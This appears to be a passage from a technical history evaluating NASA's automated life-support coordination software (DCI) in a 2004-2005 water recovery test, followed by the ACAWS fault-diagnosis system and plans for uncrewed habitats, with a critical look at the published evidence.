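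The release depended on the engineer remembering to report that he had finished. If he forgot, the analyser could stay offline and the oxygen could build up, while his colleagues could not get permission to work on the same equipment.

### What counted as a conflict

The authorisation manager divided the water recovery system into the complete system and its four subsystems. Its rule was:

**Grant a person permission for x only if nobody else has permission for x, for any part of x, or for a system that contains x.**

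If one engineer had permission for the reverse osmosis unit, another could get permission for the PPS but not for the whole system. If a job affected several subsystems, or the flow of water between them, the manager locked the whole system.

By 2004, the software supported four activities. Applying the rule to their published descriptions gives these scopes:

| Activity | Preparation | Equipment locked |
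|---|---|---|
| Clearing growth from the biological water processor's tubes by hand | Keep water flowing and suspend the automatic shutdowns for abnormal tube pressure | Biological water processor |
| Running an extra cleaning of the reverse osmosis membranes | Shut down the reverse osmosis unit | Reverse osmosis unit |
| Replacing those membranes | Shut down the unit and put the subsystems before and after it on standby | Whole system |
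| Calibrating the biological water processor's pressure sensors | Put the processor on standby and disconnect it from the subsystems after it | Whole system |

One engineer could therefore clear the tubes while another ran an extra membrane cleaning. But during a pressure calibration, nobody else could get permission for any job, even one on the PPS unrelated to the sensors.

Martin and colleagues would have preferred to allow two jobs at once whenever their settings were compatible and no action in one affected the same component or reading as an action in the other. Their models were not detailed enough for this, because they covered how to prepare the equipment for each job but left out the work itself for the three manual activities. The developers found that two jobs could interfere even when their preparations were compatible, so they locked whole subsystems. They saw no disadvantage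 in this for the few activities they had considered.

The rule also left out 3T, which did not yet hold permissions, so a person could get permission to work on a subsystem while 3T was performing a critical operation there. The developers planned to let 3T hold permissions so that people would not unknowingly interrupt its work.

### Emergency override and return to automation

A strict lock can be dangerous in a life-support system. Suppose one engineer has locked the whole water system to calibrate pressure sensors when a pump elsewhere starts to run dry. A colleague beside the pump should not have to wait for the calibration to finish.

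The design therefore included an emergency override, but the two descriptions from 2004 disagree about whether it was finished. Schreckenghost and colleagues write that DCI "permits" a user to override a refusal in an emergency. Martin and colleagues, who describe the software in more detail, write that they were still building the override and the rules for notifying other people affected by it. Their account is probably more accurate about what worked at the time.

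In the meantime, an engineer who was refused could ask the other person to release the equipment, or read the list of conflicts and go ahead manually. Policy required him to wait, but little could stop him, because although some commands through 3T needed a password, anyone in the laboratory could switch off a pump by hand. The engineers asked permission mainly to avoid conflicts and to get help with the preparation.

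Overrides would also complicate the return to automation. Suppose two engineers need the same pump off, and one has started work under an override. If the software restores the former settings when the first engineer finishes, it will turn the pump on while the other is still working. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe release simply as a return to the control software's former state. Martin and colleagues had only preliminary algorithms for deciding which changes to undo and which to keep for another job still under way.

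### What the water test used

The following table separates the functions in use from those that the team had only built in part or planned:

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
| Assigning, tracking and reassigning repair tasks | In use in the 2004–2005 test |
| Group display | In use in the 2004–2005 test |
| Remote replanning by the Coordinator | Added during deployment and in use |
| Partial suspension of 3T, with continued monitoring | Used in the earlier air and water tests |
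| Command authorisation | Built for four activities, with no reported use in the 2004–2005 test |
| Emergency override and return to automation after overlapping jobs | In development in 2004 |
| Checks on users' credentials, and permissions for 3T | Planned in 2004 |

Schreckenghost and colleagues list command authorisation among DCI's capabilities in their 2005 paper but give no result for it in their evaluation of the test. The test may have offered little occasion to use it, because the four activities the software supported all concerned the biological water processor or the reverse osmosis unit, while DCI supervised only the PPS that year. Unless the developers added an unreported PPS procedure, there was no opportunity to use the software for the activities it supported.

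### Permission without a check on understanding

The authorisation software did not check the engineer's qualifications or whether he understood the situation. Martin and colleagues assumed that everyone requesting permission had the necessary skills and certificates, and wrote that the process was mainly for "coordination rather than access control". Users had to log in to DCI, but this only identified them.

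Even with the planned credential check, a qualified engineer could arrive at five in the morning without knowing that a colleague had left a pump off because its seal was leaking. The authorisation manager could show that nobody else had permission to work on the pump, and the helper program could show that it was off. Neither stored the colleague's reason for leaving it off, so the engineer could get permission for a procedure that restarted the pump.

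The repair task had the same limit. An acknowledgement showed that the engineer had accepted the job, and a login at the laboratory suggested that he had arrived, but he could acknowledge the task and log in without opening the situation summary.

The engineer's understanding mattered more when permission to do a repair also removed a protection. To let an engineer clear growth from the biological water processor by hand, the software suspended the shutdowns that normally followed abnormal tube pressure, so he had to recognise dangerous pressure himself. The permission kept colleagues from requesting the same equipment, but it did not establish that he knew the shutdowns were off or what pressure was safe.

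Software could ask an engineer to confirm such facts before it granted permission, but a button click would be weak evidence that the engineer had understood them. A longer check could delay an urgent repair, so it would make more sense for a planned calibration than for a pump about to run dry.

The 2002 design included another safeguard, an assistant that would detect when a person's action might harm the life-support environment. It could have caught some misunderstandings by their effects, such as an unexpected fall in oxygen after somebody had put a sensor back online too soon, but only after the mistake had happened. The prototype that Schreckenghost and colleagues described that year did not include this assistant.

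## What failed and what worked in the 2004–2005 water test

Engineers could use DCI's summaries and repair tasks only after learning that something had happened. On 28 January 2004, the day DCI went into operation, the control system had a real fault, and the engineers on call did not find out until they came to work.

### A dead battery on the first day

The control system lost communication at about 5:30 in the morning. This was the most critical fault DCI could then detect, because it suspended the control software until a person reset it. The Prime's liaison agent tried to page him, but his pager's batteries had died. He learned of the fault at 9:00, when he arrived at work and logged in.

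DCI's fallback was to call on the Backup. But the engineers shared one pager, which they handed over each week with the role of Prime, so the Backup also heard nothing until he logged in at work. Schreckenghost and colleagues concluded that he would have known much earlier if he had carried a pager too.

Some staff reached the water laboratory before the Prime and realised there was a problem. They chose not to call him because they assumed he had already received a page. DCI had tried to page him, but the staff had no way of knowing that he had not received it.

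In earlier tests, no software contacted the Prime, so anyone who noticed a fault had an obvious reason to telephone. DCI weakened that reason, and on this occasion it may have made the response slower than it would have been without DCI. If the first person reached the laboratory at 7:00, for example, a call then would have alerted the Prime two hours earlier.

The Prime could also have logged in from home before leaving for work, but DCI was supposed to spare him such checks.

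Schreckenghost and colleagues mention no damage, and the PPS probably stood idle in its safe state. The same delay would have been more serious in the biological water processor. If its pump had stopped at 5:30, the Prime would have had 1.5 to 2.5 hours left at 9:00 to save the microbes.

### Pagers for everyone, and the telephone

After this failure, the team got pagers for all the control engineers and reminded staff to telephone even when DCI had sent a page. DCI also began sending notices of critical faults through several channels. Schreckenghost and colleagues described the staff's decision not to call as over-reliance on automatic paging, and advised keeping older coordination methods that worked well.

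A second pager helps when the first has a flat battery, even if nobody is at the laboratory. A telephone call can work when every pager has failed, but somebody has to be at the laboratory to notice the fault and make the call.

Extra pagers help most if they fail independently. If, for illustration, each were out of action one night in ten, the Prime's and the Backup's would both be out one night in a hundred. The real risk was probably higher than this suggests, because the engineers had the same reasons to neglect their pagers.

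### Why pagers remained unreliable

In September 2005, after the test had ended, Schreckenghost and colleagues called the unreliability of pagers one of their more surprising results. Engineers who did not need a pager for anything else forgot to carry it, change its batteries or turn it on. As a result, they sometimes learned of important notices as much as ten hours late.

Those ten-hour delays must have come after DCI's first day, when the delay was three and a half hours. A notice sent at ten in the evening might have gone unread until eight the next morning. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not say how many notices arrived late, or whether the longest delays came before or after everyone had a pager. They measured how long a user was unaware of a notice, which may differ from how long the fault lasted, because the Backup could have made the repair while the Prime's pager was off.

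Infrequent use made the problem harder to detect. DCI reported losses of communication on 28 January, 25 February and 7 April, so an engineer could have carried a dead pager for weeks without missing a page about this fault. Sending fewer unimportant pages reduces interruptions, but it also gives people fewer chances to discover that a pager does not work.

A test page at each weekly handover could have reduced this risk. The new Prime would have had to answer it before the previous one gave up the role. This would have caught a flat battery at the start of the week, but not a pager later left in another room. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not mention such a test, but they planned to investigate alternatives to pagers, such as cell phones. Someone who uses a phone every day has other reasons to carry and charge it, but may still silence it at night.

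The delays also matter for judging whether DCI was better than the old routine. If the Prime checked the system every four hours, a fault that began at a random time would wait two hours on average for his next check. If a successful page reached him immediately and a failed one left him unaware of the fault for ten hours, DCI would have had the shorter average delay as long as fewer than one page in five failed.

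This rough calculation leaves out the long gap between checks at night, which would favour DCI, and the chance that colleagues would have telephoned, which would favour the old routine. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not give the proportion of pages that failed, so their figures are not enough to settle the comparison. An average could also hide the most serious delays. A ten-hour delay, longer than the overnight gap between checks in the 2001–2002 water test, could have killed the microbes in the biological water processor.

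### Notices that went to the wrong person

Some of the problems came from DCI's notice rules, which the team had to tune before notification worked reliably. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not say how many notices failed to reach the right people before that or how long the tuning took.

They both criticized pagers and reported reliable notification in their conclusions. The two findings are compatible if "notification" means choosing the right recipient and sending the message. But the engineer at home depended on every step of delivery, including the pager's battery. He heard nothing if a rule sent the notice to a colleague or if his pager was off.

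The two problems need different remedies. The team could correct a faulty rule, but that could not make an engineer remember his pager.

### Two false alarms

The losses of communication that DCI reported on 25 February and 7 April were false alarms. The Coordinator's work could trigger a false alarm, so if the group display showed him at the facility, the Prime phoned him before responding.

The call also helped if the alarm was real, because the Coordinator was already there and usually handled the fault. If the alarm was false, he reset the control system. The Prime therefore did not need to decide from the display alone whether the fault was real, and he could avoid an unnecessary trip.

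DCI raised the alarm and showed where the Coordinator was, but the engineers worked out what had happened by talking to each other. Their call also guarded against DCI's early error in tracking locations after a logout. Schreckenghost and colleagues gave the software too much credit when they wrote in 2004 that it was effective at distinguishing false alarms from real ones.

Checking with the Coordinator resembled what the developers called a workaround, a change in the software or in working practice that limits a problem while they prepare a fix. It kept DCI in use but gave the Prime an extra step. If the notice had warned that the Coordinator was working on the control system, the Prime could have avoided looking up the location. The warning would also have helped an engineer in a car or meeting, who could not open the display.

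Two of the first three reported losses of communication were false. Three cases are too few to estimate a long-term rate, but if false alarms were frequent, the engineers could have learned to delay their response. The rule to telephone was safer than a rule to ignore alarms whenever the Coordinator was at the facility, because a real fault could happen while he was there.

### The drills of 2 and 4 March

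The team also simulated faults to test the control software, DCI and the engineers together. On 2 March, the engineers knew exactly when the fault would occur, so the drill could not test whether an unsuspecting engineer would notice a page. It could still test whether DCI detected the fault and assigned the repair, and it showed that the planner's travel estimates were too short.

Two days later, the engineers did not know when the fault would come. The team chose a time when the Prime was in an important meeting at Johnson Space Center and the Backup was in a meeting elsewhere. Even so, the group resolved the problem in about an hour.

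28 January had been harder in some ways than the unannounced drill, which Schreckenghost and colleagues called a "worst case scenario". During the drill the engineers were in meetings, so they were awake and may have had colleagues who could interrupt them. The drill also came only two days after the announced one, so they had a recent reason to carry working pagers. An unannounced drill at 5:30 in the morning, several weeks after the last page, would have tested the weakness that caused the first failure.

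The hour is also difficult to compare with other responses because Schreckenghost and colleagues do not say when each engineer received a page, who made the repair or how much of the hour he spent travelling. The result shows that the group could recover quickly when both engineers on call were busy, but not how long the same people would have taken using only telephones.

The unannounced drill also showed that the pager messages made little sense without the information on DCI's screens. An engineer in a meeting has to decide from a few words whether to leave, and a short message can be misleading. The developers reproduce a notice about the PPS from DCI's notice display that apparently reads "PPS system safe". A control engineer would understand that the software has safed the PPS, which has probably stopped, but someone who does not know the jargon could think that everything is fine.

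A more useful page about a loss of communication might state that automated control has stopped, that a person has to reset it and that the Prime has not responded. The Backup could then decide, without first finding a computer, whether to leave his meeting. Schreckenghost and colleagues do not report a later drill to test improved pager messages.

The team still learned a lot from the two drills for the effort involved. Without the drills, it might have had to wait weeks for another real fault to learn the same things.

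### Keeping DCI running

Before deployment, DCI had run for only hours at a time. At the Water Research Facility, it had to run day and night for weeks and possibly months. It kept running between PPS tests, when a prompt response was less urgent.

Its operating record improved during the year:

| Period | How often the team restarted DCI | Longest continuous run reported |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks after 28 January 2004 | Three or four times a week | Not stated |
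| By spring 2004 | About once a week | Up to a week |
| June 2004 to January 2005 | Every 11 days on average | Up to 30 days |

At first, the team restarted DCI mainly to install new versions of the software. Later restarts cleared its buffers and restored its performance after long periods of operation.

Restarts caused some of the early problems. When the team shut down one of an agent's services, parts of it could remain in memory, so the old service seemed to reappear after a restart. The developers changed the software to remove these remnants. They also made it possible to restart some parts of DCI without shutting down the rest, and DCI began warning all its users before a planned shutdown.

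The later restarts typically took less than ten minutes. With one restart every 11 days on average, that is a downtime of less than about 0.06%. At that rate, there would have been around 20 restarts from June to January, with a combined downtime of about three and a half hours if each took the full ten minutes. The dead battery on 28 January delayed a single notice by about three and a half hours.

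This calculation covers only the restarts. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe DCI's operation as nearly continuous, but do not separately count crashes or periods when DCI ran without receiving data. The time between restarts is also weak evidence of whether DCI detected every fault.

Even a ten-minute restart could leave a small gap in detection. If communication failed during the restart, DCI would probably have detected it afterwards, because the control system kept logging messages about the lost contact. But if the PPS stopped and recovered within those ten minutes, DCI might never have reported it. The 3T software would have kept controlling the hardware in either case, unless it had also failed.

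### Who would notice if DCI stopped

The warning before a planned restart was useful to engineers who were logged in, but a program that crashes unexpectedly cannot send one. In the office, the Prime might have noticed that his DCI window had stopped responding. At home, he would have had only his pager, which would have been silent whether the program had crashed or was working normally.

Under the old routine, the Prime checked the system every few hours. If monitoring had failed, he would have noticed at his next check that he could not see it. Without those checks, a DCI failure on a Friday evening could have gone unnoticed until somebody logged in or visited the laboratory.

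Even after the developers prevented data-server failures from stopping DCI's other processes, most of its Java programs still shared one virtual machine because the facility had limited computing resources. A power failure or a fault in the machine could have stopped many of them at once.

A separate monitor could have helped. DCI could have sent it a short message every minute, and the monitor could have alerted an engineer after five minutes without one. The monitor would have needed its own computer and power supply, and preferably a different way to contact people, because a broken connection on a shared network could have stopped both programs from sending alerts.

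Regular messages from DCI would show only that part of the program was running. To check the whole path, the team could have introduced a harmless test event, waited for CERA or the Event Detection Assistant to recognise it, and required an engineer to acknowledge the resulting page. The March drills worked in much the same way. They were better evidence that DCI could help an engineer than a long run without a restart, although they happened only twice in the period Schreckenghost and colleagues described in 2004.

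The absence of CERA's daily performance summary could also have revealed a failure, but only if the Prime noticed it, perhaps a day after the fault. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe no independent monitor for DCI in either their 2004 account of the deployment or their September 2005 account of the whole test.

### How strong the evidence is

The developers of DCI evaluated it themselves. Besides those two accounts, *Teams of Engineers and Agents for Managing the Recovery of Water* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2005) describes the same work, and Schreckenghost and colleagues presented results from the test in another paper that July. The papers share many authors, so they are not independent evaluations.

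Some developers also appear to have been users. In the 2004 account, the group display shows an engineer called Carroll, presumably co-author Carroll Thronesbery, and the text mentions duplicate tasks in "our schedules". People who had helped build DCI could interpret a vague notice or work around an error more easily than new users, so their experience is limited evidence of how well an astronaut or an engineer from another team would manage.

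The pager finding is more convincing, however, because these users knew why the notices mattered and had an interest in the system's success, yet some still forgot to carry or charge their pagers. The developers also had little reason to exaggerate a problem that made their system look worse.

Few incidents have been published. By spring 2004, DCI had supported seven PPS tests of up to 72 hours each, at most 21 days in total. In that period, Schreckenghost and colleagues counted one real loss of communication, two false alarms and two drills. Their September 2005 account covers the whole test but gives no total for the later months, so readers cannot compare the number of successful notices with the number of failures.

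The 2004 account concludes that the liaison agents could reliably notify engineers about important events. Yet in the only real loss of communication it describes, the notice reached no one for three and a half hours. The agent had done its part by trying to page the Prime. If "notify" means making a person aware of the fault, the evidence at that point did not support the claim.

They were more cautious about recovery times, writing that they had "anecdotal evidence" that automatic assignment could be faster than coordination by telephone. This is plausible because software can call the Backup as soon as the Prime misses his deadline, while a colleague may hesitate or need time to find the right number. But they give no recovery times for the telephone method, and the two methods were used in different tests with different equipment.

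A fair comparison would record when each fault began, when an engineer learned of it, when he reached the hardware and when the system was working again. DCI already logged the events its components exchanged, which probably included some of those times. The team could have simulated faults and had DCI assign the repair for half of them while people coordinated the rest by telephone. Without such a comparison, the hour-long recovery on 4 March shows that a quick response was possible with DCI, but not how much DCI contributed to the speed.

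The strongest claims about DCI are about safety. According to the abstract of the July 2005 paper, DCI "ensures safe, effective operations", and in September Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed that systems like it could safely give crews more responsibility for autonomous spacecraft. The PPS test only weakly supports these claims, because it was a ground test of a single water subsystem with no microbes to keep alive, and the control engineers worked alongside the people who could repair DCI. A ten-hour delay in such a test might lose a day's data, but on a spacecraft it could leave the crew short of air or water.

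## Showing the cause and consequences of a fault in later habitat systems

When the PPS shut down in November 2004, DCI's event hierarchy showed the order in which the PPS's parts had stopped. An engineer had to work out for himself what caused the shutdown, what other equipment it affected, whether a backup remained, and what would happen if he restarted something. NASA's Ames Research Center later developed the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS) to help flight controllers and astronauts answer these questions.

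People often need to know a fault's cause and consequences before they have finished diagnosing it. Wu and Vera's *Capability Considerations for Enhancing Safety on Long Duration Crewed Missions* gives an example from the International Space Station. On 11 December 2013, one of the station's two external cooling loops shut down, halving that cooling capacity. Software had apparently switched off the loop's pump because the ammonia in it was getting too cold. Flight controllers traced the problem to a valve that regulated the flow of cold ammonia. While they tried to restart the pump and move the valve, they shifted heat to the other loop and turned off equipment to reduce the load. The repair took 14 days and two spacewalks. A dedicated team for a fault like this could involve up to 150 people, far more than a spacecraft could carry.

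### From sensor readings to possible causes

ACAWS used a diagnostic program called TEAMS, from Qualtech Systems. Engineers first build a model that links each possible failure to the sensor readings it would disturb. TEAMS converts the model into a matrix of failures and tests. Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues explain in *A system for fault management for NASA's Deep Space Habitat* that a 1 means a test can detect a failure and a 0 means it cannot. During operation, other software reduces each reading to "pass" or "fail", and TEAMS looks for the failures that could produce the current pattern of results.

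McCann, Spirkovska and Smith, in *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work*, illustrate this with a life-support pump that gets its electricity through a power controller. Three sensors measure the current going to the pump, the pump's speed and the flow of fluid beyond it. Their example gives this matrix:

| Failure | Current test | Speed test | Flow test |
|---|---|---|---|
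| Power controller stuck off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pump failed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed sensor failed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flow sensor failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the current, speed and flow readings are all too low, TEAMS diagnoses a fault in the power controller, because that one failure would explain all three readings. If the current is normal but the speed and flow are low, the controller must be working, so TEAMS diagnoses a pump fault. If only the speed is low, it diagnoses a fault in the speed sensor, because a failed pump would have reduced the flow too.

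The diagnosis depends on which failures the engineers included in the model. A broken winding in the pump's motor, for example, would also stop the current, so all three tests would fail and this simple model would wrongly identify the power controller as the cause. If the engineers added the broken winding to the model, its row would also be 1, 1, 1, and TEAMS would report both failures as an ambiguity group, a set of possible failures that each explain the test results. This diagnosis would be less precise, but it would include the real cause.

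Ambiguity groups are hard to avoid because designers often cannot include enough sensors to tell every failure apart, or choose not to. ACAWS can recommend a test for a person to carry out to narrow a group down.

### What a failure affects

ACAWS distinguishes between equipment that has failed and equipment that has only lost something it needs. The difference matters for repairs because replacing a burned-out bulb restores the light, but replacing a good bulb during a power cut does not.

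A second program finds the affected equipment by starting at the failed component and following its connections through the model. *A system for fault management and fault consequences analysis*, by Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes how the program combines the results for several failures. Suppose failure A would disable a lamp and a radio, and failure B would disable the radio and a drill. If both failures are confirmed, all three devices are affected. If A and B form an ambiguity group, only the radio is certain to be affected, while the lamp and drill may be.

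The displays mark these differences on a diagram of the system:

| Marking | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Red X in a yellow triangle | This component has failed |
| Question mark on a yellow rectangle | This component may be the cause |
| Stylised E | The failure has affected this component |
| E with a question mark | The failure may have affected this component, depending on the cause |
| E with ∩, the mathematical sign for an intersection | The failure has affected this component, whichever suspect is the cause |
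| Two vertical stripes | This component has lost a backup |

The developers reused the diagnostic model so that diagnoses and effects would not contradict each other. But TEAMS models connect failures to tests and do not fully describe how one component affects the next, so the modellers had to add rules by hand for how each kind of component passes on a fault. A mistake in those rules could give a supervisor the wrong list of consequences even when the diagnosis is correct.

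Mission control already had a tool, CRANS, that worked from rules its operators wrote. Colombano and colleagues report that the operators struggled to keep those rules up to date as the space station changed. ACAWS was meant to reduce this work by using engineering models of the spacecraft, though someone would still have to keep the models accurate.

### Two converters and a spotlight

The developers tested ACAWS on the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of a spacecraft's living and working quarters. One of the habitat's power distribution units supplied two converters, which provided 28-volt and 24-volt power to different equipment. McCann and colleagues use a fault there to show how an imaginary flight controller would use the displays.

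The 28-volt converter fails, but the sensor readings would look the same if the 24-volt converter had failed. ACAWS marks both with question marks. The controller already knows that some equipment is out of action whichever converter is at fault, so she can start planning without it. To find the cause, she opens a recommended procedure for the crew:

1. Point a camera at a certain external spotlight.
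2. Command the spotlight to turn on.
3. Check the camera picture to see whether it is lit.
4. Enter "Pass" or "Fail".

The spotlight stays dark, and the result is "Fail". Because the spotlight gets its power only through the 28-volt converter, ACAWS now identifies that converter as the cause. It clears the question marks and shows only the equipment that the 28-volt failure affects.

A lit spotlight would have been stronger evidence than a dark one because it would have shown that the 28-volt converter was working. A dark spotlight might only have had a burned-out bulb, in which case ACAWS could have identified the wrong converter. The crew could guard against this by testing a second device on the same supply.

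### Lost backups and "what-if" questions

A fault can leave everything running and still make the system less safe. In another example from McCann and colleagues, a port on the power unit gets stuck in the off position, and the 28-volt converter switches to its backup supply. The converter and the equipment it powers keep working, but a failure in the backup would now stop them all. ACAWS marks four components as having lost their backup.

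Losing a backup can matter as much as a visible breakdown. The space shuttle had two Freon loops to carry away heat, and flight rules required it to leave orbit immediately if a fault forced a switch to the backup loop. On two missions, flow in the primary loop fell low enough that controllers spent hours analysing whether they had to switch.

Supervisors could also use ACAWS to explore failures that had not happened. A user selected a component, chose "Suppose Health: Failed" and saw what else would be affected. The display showed which other failures would produce the same readings, so a trainee who "failed" the 28-volt converter would learn that its failure was hard to distinguish from that of the 24-volt converter. Parts of the display turned orange and an "F" marked the affected components so that users would not mistake an imagined failure for a real one.

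McCann and colleagues describe a similar option for changing a switch setting, which would let a supervisor preview a possible next step. The version the developers tested in September 2012 could show the effects of only one imagined failure at a time, and they were still adding switch settings and combinations of failures.

These additions would help controllers look for the "next worst failure", the one that would do the most harm given what has already broken. Which failure is worst depends on the phase of the mission. Just before an engine burn, for example, it might be in the engine's backup power supply, which may no longer matter once the burn is over. ACAWS did not yet account for the phase.

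The team did connect an early version of another function to NASA's scheduling software. In one demonstration, a failure of the 24-volt converter prevented an astronaut from doing a planned inspection. ACAWS recommended switching to another power port and estimated how long this would take. The scheduling software then added the repair and moved the inspection to the end of the astronaut's day.

A supervisor also needs to know how soon to act, which the engineer had to work out from DCI's displays. *From Diagnosis to Action* describes plans for a Failure Response Advisor that would recommend what to do, state how long the operators had to do it, and explain why it mattered. Its advice would depend on how critical the failure was, how long the failure's effects took to appear, and how long repairs would take.

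### Faults outside the model

Like CERA, TEAMS can recognise only what somebody has defined in advance. ACAWS therefore also included a program that learned what normal operation looked like. It grouped past readings into ranges that occurred together and measured how far new readings fell outside those groups.

For example, suppose a pump has run slowly with a low flow and fast with a high flow. If it now runs fast with a low flow, each reading is within its usual range, but the combination is new. The program would give this combination a high deviation score, even if no engineer had foreseen the fault. The program could show which readings were unusual but not why, and a harmless new way of operating the pump could also score highly.

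The developers hoped to let the program keep learning as the habitat ran. People would then not have to retrain it, but the program could come to treat a slowly developing fault as normal.

Unforeseen faults were still the main gap when NASA held a meeting on crew autonomy in August 2018. In *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, Wu and Vera (2019) concluded that existing technology could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and that people usually solved the rest through expertise and creative thinking. A supervisor facing an unforeseen fault therefore needs the underlying readings and system diagrams as well as the software's diagnosis.

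### What the user tests found

NASA evaluated ACAWS in the habitat three times:

| Test | People and setting | Use of ACAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Desert field test, September 2011 | Three flight controllers evaluated it, with the habitat in Arizona and a simulated delay in communication with Houston | Diagnosing planted power faults |
| Autonomous Mission Operations, May and June 2012 | Crews of four worked with flight controllers at eight console positions | Diagnosing power and simulated water-transfer faults |
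| Mission Operations Test, September 2012 | Four people lived in the habitat for ten days | Diagnosing faults in four power ports and exploring "what-if" failures |

The flight controllers in the first test viewed the system and its effect on their workload favourably, but Colombano and colleagues report no scores.

The second test had the most informative design. In *Autonomous Mission Operations*, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues had crews repeat a two-hour schedule of 12 activities with one-way communication delays of 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds and 300 seconds. Some runs were uneventful, while others included equipment failures or a medical emergency. The crews first used tools like those on the space station, and later ACAWS, text messaging and a new procedure display.

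When the delay increased from 50 to 300 seconds, crew workload rose with the older tools but fell or stayed level with the newer ones. Crews and flight controllers also found it easier to coordinate their work with the newer tools. These preliminary results are encouraging, but the crews always used the older tools first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The test also introduced several tools together, so it cannot show how much ACAWS contributed.

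One flight controller commented that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". This suggests that ACAWS saved work, but it doesn't show that the controllers checked its recommendations before agreeing. The researchers had planted faults that the software could diagnose or narrow to a small group. A test with some wrong diagnoses would have shown whether the controllers noticed them.

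Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a larger version of ACAWS for the Orion spacecraft. It covered about 3,500 ways equipment could fail and monitored about 2,500 items of data once a second. The team tested it on data from Orion's first test flight, to which they added simulated signs of faults. Flight controllers judged that it would help them respond faster and more accurately if they had enough training.

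For seven months, crews on the space station used related software to manage a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, including planning work and diagnosing faults. They used it on 22 occasions, and the crew and software together managed the analyser's activities successfully 88% of the time. Frank does not divide the remaining 12% between human and software errors or compare the success rate with ground control's.

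### Procedures that people and software can share

Once a supervisor knows the cause, somebody has to carry out the repair procedure. Station procedures in 2007 were text documents that people followed while entering commands on separate displays. The one for starting the air-revitalisation system was 19 pages long. In *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost (2007) proposed electronic procedures that both people and software could follow. All three had worked on Johnson's earlier life-support tests.

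A user could set each step to manual, automatic or consent, within limits approved beforehand. In a manual step, a person acts and checks the result. In an automatic step, the software does both. In a consent step, the software waits for a person's approval before acting. This consent applies to a single step, unlike DCI's command authorisation, which kept two people from working on the same equipment.

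One of their examples fills the cold loop of a water distiller. It may begin only when the distiller is turning at 1,200 revolutions per minute:

1. Apply a vacuum to the distiller.
2. Open the valve to the product tank.
3. Open the purified-water valve.
4. Wait until the loop is full.
5. Close the purified-water valve.

If this takes more than 60 seconds, the procedure stops and reports a failure. A person can do the valve work by hand while the software still checks that the distiller is ready.

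Suppose time runs out during the fourth step and another engineer takes over. The published outline has no instruction to close the purified-water valve after a failure, so the valve may still be open. She could miss this if she sees only that the procedure failed. If the display marks the third step as complete and the fifth as not started, she knows to check the valve first.

The record is less reliable for manual steps, because the software may have to infer progress from sensor readings or ask the person.

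Kortenkamp and colleagues had tried electronic procedures on a simulation of the station's power system but had not yet run their planned tests with the distiller. In the 2012 habitat experiment, crews and flight controllers shared a display that tracked the current step and listed active and completed procedures. Frank and colleagues explain that controllers could follow the crew's progress without asking for updates. With a delay of 300 seconds, however, they would have seen a 60-second procedure begin four minutes after it should have ended. They could still use the record to catch up, but it would have reached them too late to stop a mistake.

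NASA also demonstrated automated procedures on the space station. An operator could start or shut down a rack of experiment equipment with a single action, and the procedures used 59 commands and monitored 236 items of data. Flight controllers ran the first demonstration from the ground, and astronauts ran the second.

### Habitats with nobody on board

Nobody can point a camera or turn a hand valve in an empty habitat. NASA faced this problem in its plans for Gateway, a small space station near the Moon. In 2019, Frank wrote that four astronauts would occupy Gateway for only a few months a year. When empty, the planned station was required to operate for up to 21 days without any communication from the ground.

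NASA had tested some of the necessary software in a simulated habitat at Johnson. *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, describes a test that combined real and simulated equipment, with 13 devices drawing power. The eight scenarios included normal operation and faults, and centred on a 55-minute period when the habitat was in shadow and relied on batteries. The software monitored 208 items of data and could respond to 159 faults. Every program worked as its developers intended, but 21 days is about 550 times as long as the period of shadow.

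The test suggests what a supervisor would need to know after a long silence. When the power controller detected a fault, it rerouted electricity to the most important equipment and turned off other devices if necessary. It then sent the program that managed the habitat a report of the fault, the devices it had turned off and the energy still available, and the program made a new schedule.

A person regaining contact would need the same three facts, along with their history. A silent device might have failed, lost its power supply, or been switched off to save energy. If an engineer mistook the last case for a fault and turned the device back on, she could drain the batteries. She would also need to know which backups the habitat had already used, because a habitat that looks healthy on day 21 could have been running on its last power supply since day 3.

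The full log would be too long to read quickly, because the simulated habitat updated its schedule every five minutes, which would produce about 6,000 schedules in 21 days. A useful summary would start with the current state and the time left for any urgent decision, then list the faults, the software's responses and the remaining uncertainties. As in DCI's Situation Viewer, the engineer should be able to open the readings behind each conclusion.

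Ambiguity groups could also last longer in an empty habitat. Ground controllers might be able to run the spotlight test remotely once they had contact, but a test that requires physical work would have to wait for a crew or a robot. Until then, the display should keep showing every remaining possible fault, so that arriving astronauts do not mistake the fault the software ranks most likely for a confirmed diagnosis.
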